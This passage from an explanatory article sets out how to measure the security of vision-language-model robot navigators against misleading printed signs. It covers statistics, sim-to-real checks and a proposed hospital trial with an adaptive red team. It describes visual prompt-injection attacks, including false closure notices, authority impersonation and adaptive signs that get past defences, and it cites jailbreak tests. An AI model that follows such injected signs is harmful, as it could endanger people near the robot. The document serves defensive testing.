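The threshold for an attack's success is also unclear. Liu and colleagues set it at five standard deviations of SPL but don't say which runs they used to calculate the standard deviation. With an average SPL of 0.143, the standard deviation across tasks would probably be around 0.3. Five times that is 1.5, and no run's score could fall that far because SPL lies between 0 and 1. They presumably used another standard deviation, perhaps from repeated measurements, and the ASR could change with that choice.

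The paper also does not give the number of test episodes. The 100 instructions it mentions were used to optimize the injected text. If the 75% comes from 12 successes in 16 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 51% to 90%. With 75 successes in 100 runs, the range would be 66% to 82%.

For the drone navigator, Liu and colleagues count any deviation caused by the injection as a complete failure, which gives an attack success rate of 100%. Their headline figure of 87.5% averages this with the 75% rate indoors, so it combines results counted under two different rules.

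The attack's injected text probably made an already weak navigator's indoor routes worse. A score for how closely the route follows the reference path fell from 37.95 to 29.96, and a score for how much of that path the agent covers fell from 39.70 to 34.13. These drops do not show that the attack stopped three out of four missions that would otherwise have succeeded.

### How many runs a comparison needs

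A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is because of the limited number of runs. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For a measured rate *p̂* from *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

( *p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

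| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One success in ten runs | 10% | 2–40% |
| JanusVLN on the Tongji robot, 22 of 100 | 22% | 15–31% |
| CLASH on the Tongji robot, 51 of 100 | 51% | 41–61% |
| Direct attacks on Gemini in *BadNAVer*'s physical trial, 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Camouflaged attacks on Gemini in the same trial, 2 of 5 | 40% | 12–77% |

The first interval also appears in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which gives the interval for every possible result of ten trials. The two Tongji intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the two navigators is probably not due to chance. The intervals for the physical trial in *BadNAVer* overlap, and five runs per attack are far too few to rank the attacks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about individual tasks. With 100 episodes, the interval for a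 rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way.

Comparing clean and attacked runs requires more data than estimating one rate, because both rates are uncertain. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent runs per condition is approximately

*n* = ( 1.96 · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) )² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

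Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the clean and attacked success rates, and *p̄* is their average. If an attack lowers success from 51% to 31%, *n* is about 94 runs per condition, or 188 in total. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and the models that control them, gives about 356 runs per condition to distinguish 60% from 70%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

Detecting an attack takes more runs when the robot already navigates poorly without one. An attack that halves a success rate of 51% takes about 56 runs per condition to detect, while one that halves a rate of 22% takes about 178. A study with ten runs per condition can easily miss a serious attack, so finding no significant difference is not evidence that the robot is secure.

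These calculations assume independent runs, but runs in the same building often fail for the same reason. CLASH's seven collisions at Tongji, for instance, all happened in two of the ten scenes. If *m* runs share a scene and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.2, 100 runs count as about 36, and the interval around 51% widens from 41–61% to roughly 35–66%. More runs in the same corridor would not help much, since they say little about other corridors.

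Researchers can reduce the number of runs by giving each task a clean and an attacked run from the same starting point, so that differences in difficulty between tasks matter less. They can also use a sequential test, which lets them check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one such test that reduced the number of trials by up to 32% at equal accuracy.

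Simulated runs can partly replace physical ones. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, one method reduces the number of hardware trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated. For attacks that depend on how a real camera captures a sign, researchers would first have to show that simulated and real results agree.

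### What zero collisions in 100 runs means

A robot that completes 100 runs without a collision may still have a collision rate of about 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no collisions in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true collision rate were 3%, about one in 20 series of 100 runs would contain no collisions. At that rate, a hotel robot that makes 50 trips a day would have one or two collisions every day. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a collision, or 150 hours of driving at three minutes per run.

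The same calculation applies to defences. RoboGuard blocked all 35 jailbreak prompts on a physical robot, but its true failure rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 8%.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those tested. Testing CLASH only in the eight Tongji scenes where it had no collisions would have given an upper bound of about 4% on the collision rate from 80 runs, but no warning about the low steps in the other two scenes.

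### Why an average does not limit a searching attacker

Reliability tests usually average over ordinary conditions, such as different rooms and times of day. An attacker looks for the condition in which the robot fails. If *F*(*c*) is the failure rate under condition *c*, the average over *m* conditions is

(1/*m*) · Σ *F*(*c*)

while the attacker wants the maximum of *F*(*c*). If one sign in a hundred always misleads the robot and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is 1%. An attacker who finds that sign succeeds every time.

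If none of 100 randomly chosen signs misleads the robot, the share of all possible signs that would mislead it is probably below 3%. But an attacker who can choose from a million combinations of wording, colour and position could still have up to 30,000 that work.

In the drone-landing test by Burbano and colleagues, the best combination of phrase and colour worked almost three times as often as the average phrase in plain colours. A developer who tested only the plain signs would have underestimated the risk.

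Studies that search for an attack should report how many attempts the search used and how the success rate grew with that number. The final rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because a longer or better search might find a more effective attack.

The attack with the highest success rate also needs a fresh set of runs. If 20 useless signs each get ten runs, and the robot fails 20% of runs regardless of the sign, there is almost an even chance that at least one sign will have five or more failures. Repeating the test with only that sign would probably show that its apparent success was luck.

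Testing alone can't give a firm upper bound on how often untried attacks would succeed. Limits outside the model, such as a keep-out zone around a staircase, can provide one for some outcomes, because researchers can test whether the zone keeps the robot out instead of trying every sign an attacker might use.

### Severity, recovery and false refusals

Two attacks with the same success rate can cause different amounts of harm. One might make a robot wait in a corridor, while the other sends it into a person. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that similar success rates can also come with different failures in ordinary tests. Two versions of a robot's software placed an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first version failed, it usually hadn't grasped the bar or had dropped it. The second always picked the bar up but sometimes put it in the wrong place. The researchers recommend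 answering a list of yes-or-no questions for each run, including whether the robot collided with anything, and describing how it failed.

For a navigator, the list could separate a delay, a wrong but permitted destination, entry into a forbidden area, contact with an object, and contact with a person. Researchers should also record the speed at contact, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy of the impact.

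The harmfulness scores in *BadNAVer* can't replace such measurements because they partly reflect the wording of the request. Requests for physical harm and property damage scored higher than requests to invade privacy, and the paper attributes the difference to aggressive verbs such as "crush".

Near misses provide information even when there are no collisions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. It shows whether a run broke a rule and by what margin. For a rule that the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people, the margin is

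min over *t* of (*d_t* − 0.5)

where *d_t* is the distance to the nearest person at time *t*. A closest approach of 0.3 metres gives −0.2, and one of 0.8 metres gives +0.3. If an attack lowers the typical margin from +0.3 to +0.02, it has made the robot more dangerous even if no run has broken the rule yet.

The same language can express time to recovery, meaning how long the robot takes to return to its task after an attack has diverted it. With *e* as the distance from the planned route in metres, one possible rule is

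□( *e* > 1 → ◇_[0,20] *e* ≤ 1 )

The square means "always", and the diamond means "at some point within the next 20 seconds". A robot satisfies the rule if, every time it strays more than a metre from its route, it gets back to within a metre in 20 seconds or less. This measure distinguishes a sign that causes one wrong turn from one that ruins the whole trip.

An average recovery time can mislead if it leaves out the runs in which the robot never recovered. If six of ten diverted robots return after an average of eight seconds and the other four never return, the average describes only the six that recovered. Reporting that six of ten recovered within the time limit avoids this problem.

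A security test also has to count false refusals, or a defence could score well by refusing everything. These counts need uncertainty intervals too. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks in its physical trial, but that result is compatible with a true false-refusal rate as high as 28%.

An attacker may also want the robot to refuse its task. If a false "closed" sign makes a delivery robot turn back, a study that counts only harmful movements as successful attacks would record a successful defence.

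## How to test security on a physical robot

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, using a written instruction and its camera to find the way. At a junction, someone has taped up a false notice that the usual corridor is closed and deliveries go through the isolation unit, which the robot must not enter. A security test should show how often the robot follows the notice, what happens when it does, and how often it goes wrong without the notice.

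Published studies describe methods for most parts of such a test, but these come mainly from work on robot arms or on navigation without an attacker. Combining these methods into one procedure is a proposal, as are all the numbers for the hospital.

### Harms, attacker and fixed settings

The testers first list the harms they are looking for, because the list determines what they measure. Li and colleagues link 13 types of attack on robots to real-world dangers, such as collisions, broken safety rules and, when an attack corrupts the robot's memory, repeated unsafe behaviour. Their table is a useful checklist, but a term like "collision risk" is too vague to score. The testers and the ward staff could agree on five outcomes with clear thresholds:

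- The robot touches a person.
- It crosses a line on the floor at the entrance to the isolation unit.
- It stands within 1.5 metres of a fire exit for more than 30 seconds.
- It delivers to the wrong ward.
- It arrives more than ten minutes late.

The next step is to define the threat model. Wang and colleagues' survey of navigation safety classifies attackers as users or third parties, and attacks as white-box or black-box. A test also needs to specify what the attacker can touch and for how long. In the hospital, the attacker is a visitor who has watched the robot for a day and can print a sign. The visitor can try out signs on a public model at home but doesn't know the robot's prompt and can't access its network.

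Wang and colleagues also assume that people usually can't detect the disturbance, but people can see a sign in a corridor. The testers should ask staff how soon they would take such a sign down. If staff would remove it within half an hour, an attack that needs the sign to stay up for a week is outside the threat model.

The testers then freeze the configuration of the system they are testing. Zhou and colleagues did this before each simulated run, and their results show that the same model can perform very differently in different setups. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the goal in 83% of runs when it decided for itself when to look and move, but in 62% when it worked inside SmartWay, a navigation system with a predefined sequence of steps. GPT-5.5 improved from 46% to 67% when it chose among suggested waypoints instead of basic moves. The test record should therefore include the model version,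 the full prompt, the surrounding software, the camera's position and exposure, and the robot's speed.

An unstable connection to the provider caused many runs with Alibaba's Qwen models to reach the 40-minute time limit, which affected their success rates. In the hospital, the software should therefore also log the delay of every call to the model.

A provider can also change a hosted model during the study. One proposed safeguard is to send the same 50 stored camera images to the model before each session. If the answers differ by more than they did in repeated trials on the first day, the testers pause the study and find out why.

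### Screening signs in simulation

Trying hundreds of signs on a physical robot is impractical, so testing starts on a computer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, also began with digital experiments that compared models and wordings on a large scale, then used physical ones to find out whether the weaknesses persisted. One digital experiment used 100 pictures with exit-direction signs. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing its answer to the added text.

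That definition makes sense for smart glasses, because a wearer who hears the explanation can distrust it. A robot that drives into the isolation unit causes the harm regardless of the explanation it writes, so the hospital test should count both cases.

A test should vary the owner's instruction as well as the sign. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon and Muthugala (2026) tested 20 attack texts on a sorting robot controlled by a vision-language model. The texts fell into four categories: indirect signage, redefinition of the task, impersonation of an authority, and instructions that conflict with the owner's. They used three physical layouts and three versions of the owner's command, which differed in how specifically they named the destination and how explicitly they stated the rules. In the hospital test, one instruction could name only the ward and another could describe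 the whole route. A false closure sign may have more influence when the instruction leaves the route open.

The testers scan the corridors to make a virtual copy and place 200 signs in it that vary in wording, size and position. They then select 12 for tests with a real camera: the four most effective, four chosen at random from the rest, and four that had no effect in the simulator. We propose including the last group because if one of those signs misleads the model through the real camera, the simulator is missing attacks that matter.

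### Checking whether the simulator predicts the robot

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, developed a way to check a navigation simulator against a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it, and ran nine navigation models in both the room and its virtual copy. The wheeled robot had to reach given coordinates, not follow language instructions. Its starting points and goals matched the simulator's, and each model attempted each route three times. The 405 physical runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

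The sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) summarizes how well the two sets of results agree:

SRCC = Σ (*x_i* − *x̄*)(*y_i* − *ȳ*) / √( Σ (*x_i* − *x̄*)² · Σ (*y_i* − *ȳ*)² )

Here *x_i* is navigator *i*'s score in simulation, *y_i* is its score on the robot, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. This is the Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that navigators with higher simulated scores also do better on the robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review of such comparisons, points out that simulated results offer little guidance when the value is near 0.

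The SRCC for success was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 navigation challenge. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results on the robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with and without sliding along obstacles, and with 11 levels of simulated motor noise. Without sliding or noise, the SRCC for success rose to 0.844. The SRCC for SPL, a success measure that accounts for path length, rose from 0.603 to 0.875. Removing 5% of the triangles in the scanned virtual room lowered the SRCC by 23%.

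With only nine models, the correlation of 0.844 has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best of 22 settings using the same physical runs they used to report the improvement, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new data. The hospital testers could avoid this by adjusting their simulator in some corridors and checking it in others.

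Later studies, mostly of robot arms and hands, found very different correlations between simulated and real results (SRCC). In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the SRCC across four tasks was −0.475 with a standard benchmark and 0.895 with a simulator that closely matched the real experiments. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but less certain results for opening and closing things. Prompt wording also affected the simulated success rate in that study, so a check with one instruction may not hold for another.

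How closely simulated results match real ones depends heavily on what a study compares. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) ranked nine robot models in simulation and in reality, and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 between the two. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 across 22 combinations of robot and task. But a correlation across different tasks can be high just because the same tasks are hard in both settings, even if the simulation doesn't show which of two models is better at the same task.

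A correlation also has weaknesses as a measure. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) points out that a useful simulator only has to put the systems in the right order, so the relationship doesn't need to be linear. Rank correlations solve this problem but treat a swap between two nearly equal systems like a swap between a good one and a bad one. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the difference into account:

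MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ_*i* max_*j* |*y_i* − *y_j*| · 𝟙[(*x_i* < *x_j*) ≠ (*y_i* < *y_j*)]

The bracket is 1 if the simulator puts systems *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For two navigators that succeed in 51% and 49% of runs on the robot, a wrong order gives an MMRV of 0.02. If they succeed in 51% and 22%, the MMRV is 0.29. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends such paired measurements because a simulator that looks realistic may not predict how a robot behaves.

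None of these measures shows whether the simulated rates are accurate. If a simulator overstated every navigator's success rate by 30 percentage points, it would still get a perfect SRCC of 1 and MMRV of 0. A hospital needs an accurate rate to know how often its robot will enter the isolation unit.

### Why the correlation may fail under attack

A simulator that predicts clean runs well can still be wrong about an attack. In this invented example, the simulator gets the order of three navigators right when there is no sign:

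| Navigator | Clean, simulator | Clean, robot | With sign, simulator | With sign, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 30% | 18% |

The correlation is 1 for the clean runs and −0.4 for the attacked ones. This could happen if the simulator rendered the sign's letters too poorly for any model to read. On the robot, navigator A would read the sign best and follow it most often. The clean runs would not reveal the problem, because the robot can complete them without reading anything.

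An attacker's search can also exploit errors in the simulator. In the tests by Kadian and colleagues, navigators trained by trial and error learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls in the simulator. Software that searches for an effective sign could find one that works only because of how the simulator renders light or text. The measured success rate would then be too high, and signs that work on the robot might go undetected.

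The SRCC also compares navigators with each other, but screening compares signs. The testers therefore need a correlation across signs. For each sign *j*, they can calculate the effect

*d_j* = *w_j* − *w_0*

where *w_j* is the share of images in which the navigator chooses the wrong corridor with the sign present, and *w_0* is the share without it. They do this once with simulated images and once with real camera frames, and correlate the two sets of effects. This measure is a proposal. With 12 signs, even a correlation of 0.8 would have an interval of about 0.42 to 0.94, so it can expose a bad simulator but can't certify a good one.

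### Confirming the attack on real camera frames

For this step, the testers switch off the robot's motors and push it along the corridor. They take an image at each of three positions across the corridor, at four distances from the sign between 8 metres and 1 metre. They do this once in daylight and once at night, which gives 24 images for each of the 12 signs, or 288 in total, plus 24 without a sign. The navigator receives each image with the instruction, and the software logs the move the navigator would make. Burbano and colleagues tested printed signs in a similar way with their research car.

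Testers should also separately ask the model to transcribe any text in each image. Otherwise, they can't tell whether it rejected a sign or failed to detect it. Samarakoon and Muthugala found that Gemini explicitly rejected the attack texts, while GPT-4o tended to overlook them. A model that is safe because it overlooks small text may become less safe with a sharper camera or a larger sign.

The main trial on the moving robot uses the most effective sign. Two other signs, including one that appeared harmless in the simulator, get a few runs each to check the earlier steps.

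### Clean and attacked runs in random order

The main trial compares the misleading sign with four other conditions:

| Condition | Why the test includes it | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | Shows how often the robot fails anyway | Deliver by the usual corridor |
| Blank sheet in the same place | Shows the effect of an extra object | Deliver by the usual corridor |
| Unrelated notice | Shows the effect of text in general | Deliver by the usual corridor |
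| Genuine closure notice, with a barrier behind it | Shows whether the robot still uses helpful signs | Take a permitted detour or call staff |
| Misleading sign | Measures the attack | Deliver by the usual corridor, or stop and call staff |

The genuine notice prevents a robot from getting a perfect score by ignoring every sign. Chang and colleagues' tests do the same by including both helpful and misleading text. A robot that ignored every sign would miss useful warnings. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a navigation system that still interpreted warning signs correctly after researchers had digitally removed the specific instructions and left only general words such as "DANGER". In tests by Samarakoon and Muthugala, hiding all text from the model was 100% effective against the attacks, but it would also hide a genuine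 closure notice.

The trial uses 20 routes spread across a laboratory mock-up, an empty hospital wing and an office building with similar corridors. The robot runs each route three times in each of the five conditions, for a total of 300 runs. That gives 60 runs per condition, roughly enough to detect the effect of a sign that halves a success rate of about 50%. At six minutes per run, the average for Kadian and colleagues, the trial would take 30 hours.

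Robot researchers have done similar amounts of testing. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), a robot dog guided by a vision-language model drove to one or two named objects. For each of these two tasks, the researchers ran 12 episode templates, spread across four indoor scenes, ten times each. They used the same protocol to compare the normal system with a modified one. The hospital trial has fewer repeats but more routes, because further runs in the same corridor add less information than runs on a new route.

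Within each route, the testers run the five conditions in random order before starting the next round. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot arms, the team likewise tested every version of its software in random order from one starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement. Changes in daylight, wear or the operator's attention then affect all versions about equally.

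The starting positions need to match as well. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two versions of a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the starting arrangements and mostly failed from another. If one version had started mainly from easy arrangements and the other from hard ones, the first could have seemed much better. The researchers suggest using markings in the scene or image overlays to reproduce each start. In a corridor, tape on the floor is enough. Testers should also clear the robot's memory between runs, unless they are studying an attack that persists in it.

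Different institutions can hardly reproduce identical conditions, so *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks, compare two systems in each without knowing which is which, and pool the results. The hospital trial can similarly use whatever corridors each building has, as long as the clean and attacked runs take place in the same corridor.

For every run, the software records which corridor the model chose, where the robot went, and whether a lower control layer intervened. If the model chooses the isolation unit and a keep-out zone stops the robot, the attack has succeeded against the model but not against the whole system. The testers also record the robot's shortest distance to any person or dummy, its speed at any contact, and the time it needs to return to its route.

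### An attacker who adapts

A fixed sign tests only one attempt, but an attacker who finds out how a defence works can change the sign. The hospital could give a separate team a budget of 1,000 simulated queries, 100 camera frames and 20 runs on the robot. The team knows how the defence works, which makes the test harder than the threat model requires but avoids relying on secrecy. When the budget runs out, the team hands over its best sign for 120 new runs, 60 with the sign and 60 clean, in mixed order.

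Ravichandran and colleagues set a precedent for a limited budget by allowing 15 queries for each adaptive attack on RoboGuard, their plan checker. We propose splitting the budget between simulator, camera and robot. The testers should report how the attack's success grew as the team used its budget.

The team should also try attacks that a particular defence does not cover. Samarakoon and Muthugala tested masking text, protective wording in the prompt (75 to 100% effective, depending on the model) and a two-stage check (85 to 100% effective). An attacker who knew that the robot masked text could switch to arrows or symbols, and a good result against the original 20 texts would not show whether this new attack would work.

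### Judging runs without knowing the condition

Blind testing is easy when two versions of the software look the same from outside. It is harder when the test involves a sign, because anyone in the corridor can read it. The person with the emergency stop has to watch the robot and will know which condition is being tested, so someone else should judge the outcome.

To keep the judge from knowing which runs included an attack, testers can provide only the robot's path on a floor plan, its speed, and video in which software covers the place where the sign would be. The cover has to appear in every video, including those from clean runs. The judge must not see the model's written reasoning until scoring is complete. In the tests by Samarakoon and Muthugala, the model acknowledged the injected text in 99.9% of successful attacks, so its reasoning would almost always reveal that the run included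 one. Two people should judge each run separately and report how often they disagreed.

Testers also have to measure the robot's position accurately enough to judge the outcome. Kadian and colleagues checked their LiDAR-based position estimates against a measuring tape and found an average error of 7 centimetres, compared with 40 centimetres for estimates from the wheels and motion sensors. They needed this accuracy because a run counted as successful only if the robot was within 20 centimetres of the goal. At the isolation unit, a 40-centimetre error could easily record a robot on the wrong side of the line.

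### When to stop and what to report

A run ends when the robot arrives, touches anything, crosses the line at the isolation unit, leaves the test area or takes twice its normal time. Contact with a person stops the whole trial until the testers have found and removed the cause. Kadian and colleagues allowed up to 40 collisions per run, which may be reasonable for a small research robot among cardboard boxes but not for a heavy delivery robot.

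The trial can also finish early if the evidence is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run and stopping at the first positive result would produce too many false positives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a sequential method that allows repeated checks and also works with measures more detailed than success or failure. In the hospital trial, this could be how far the robot got along its route. The testers have to choose the method and set the maximum of 300 runs before they start. The early-stopping rule should apply only to the comparison of success rates, because a trial that stops early leaves more uncertainty about rare events such as collisions.

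The report should include every run, even those a supervisor stopped, because these are often the runs in which something dangerous was about to happen. Suppose that in 60 runs with the misleading sign, the robot succeeds in 30 and fails in 20, and the supervisor stops the other ten. The success rate is 60% if the stopped runs are left out and 50% if they are counted as failures. The testers should publish both figures and the reason for each stop.

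A supervisor who knows that the sign is present may also press the button sooner. Requiring the supervisor to intervene whenever the robot reaches a marked line on the floor reduces this problem. Runs with a network fault stay in the results as a separate category, because the hospital's robot will have such faults too.

### Protecting people during the test

The misleading sign must not hang in a working hospital corridor, where it could delay a nurse or send a visitor into the isolation unit. Test runs that include an attack take place in closed areas, with barriers at the entrances and no patients nearby. The robot carries fake medicine, and soft dummies stand in for people. After each run, someone removes the sign and checks it off a list.

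The speed limit should depend on how quickly a person can stop the robot. In the earlier braking example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travelled 2 metres before a person could stop it. At 0.3 metres per second, it would travel about half a metre. The trial could start at 0.3 metres per second, with the limit set in the motor controller so that the model can't override it.

A slow robot also has more time to take pictures of the sign, so results at 0.3 metres per second may not hold at normal speed. If the first runs go safely, the testers can repeat some of them faster, with only dummies in the area. All conditions have to run at the same speed for a fair comparison.

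An ethics board should review the plan before anyone other than the testers takes part. Volunteers who walk in the corridor need to know that the robot may behave wrongly and that they can leave at any time. The testers can withhold which runs contain an attack, as long as they tell volunteers beforehand that they will do this and explain everything afterwards. Consent also has to cover the camera images, especially if the robot sends them to a model on a company's server.

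### Disclosure and retesting

The testers should inform the robot's manufacturer, the model provider and the hospital before they publish. Software security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix, but fixing a weakness to misleading signs may take longer because it can require a new model. In the meantime, the hospital could keep the robot away from public corridors or require staff to approve any change of route.

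The public report can describe how the sign works and how often it succeeded without printing its exact text. The testers could share the sign privately with other laboratories, which need it to repeat the test. If people are in immediate danger, the hospital should stop using the robot rather than wait for the 90 days to pass.

A security result applies only to the model version tested. In the simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues, navigation success rose from 70.7% with Claude Opus 5 to 82.3% with Opus 5.5. Repeating the tests with the same model usually changed the score by only a few points, so an update can change navigation by much more than chance does. It might change the response to a misleading sign just as much, for better or worse.

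Repeating the full trial after every update would be expensive, so the hospital first runs the new version on all the stored camera frames and then makes 20 pairs of clean and attacked runs on the robot. The attacker also gets a small new budget, because a different sign may work even if the old one no longer does. If the results are clearly worse, or if the update changes the camera or the control software, the hospital repeats the full trial before using the new version.

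### What product rules require

European rules increasingly require manufacturers to consider attacks, but they do not describe a test like this one. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023, consolidated version of 29 May 2026), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's safety requirements covers protection against corruption. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, and manufacturers must protect control software against tampering. This section fits a paper sign poorly because the sign doesn't connect a device or change software. The requirements for control systems fit better because they cover reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead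 to a hazard. Whether a misleading sign counts as such an attempt is a matter of interpretation.

The regulation also describes the required result but not how to achieve it, as Euronorm, a seller of standards, notes in its guide *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide points to EN 50742, on protecting machinery against corruption, and IEC 62443-4-2, on industrial cybersecurity. Nemko Digital describes EN 50742 as still in development. The regulation does not set a number of test runs under attack, a limit on the attacker's resources or an acceptable failure rate.

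The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for some robots, but a 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the act's technical obligations for high-risk AI, according to EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks. The European Commission is supposed to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to Nemko Digital. The Act requires manufacturers to test their products' security regularly and to have a policy for handling vulnerability reports, which gives the hospital testers someone to contact. It doesn't specify how to test a model that might follow instructions on a printed sign.

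ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes cybersecurity where it affects safety. It applies to industrial robots and the work cells around them, not to service robots in hospitals. Its methods can still help testers check, for example, whether a hospital robot's emergency stop works, but the testers have to decide which signs to try and how many wrong turns to allow.
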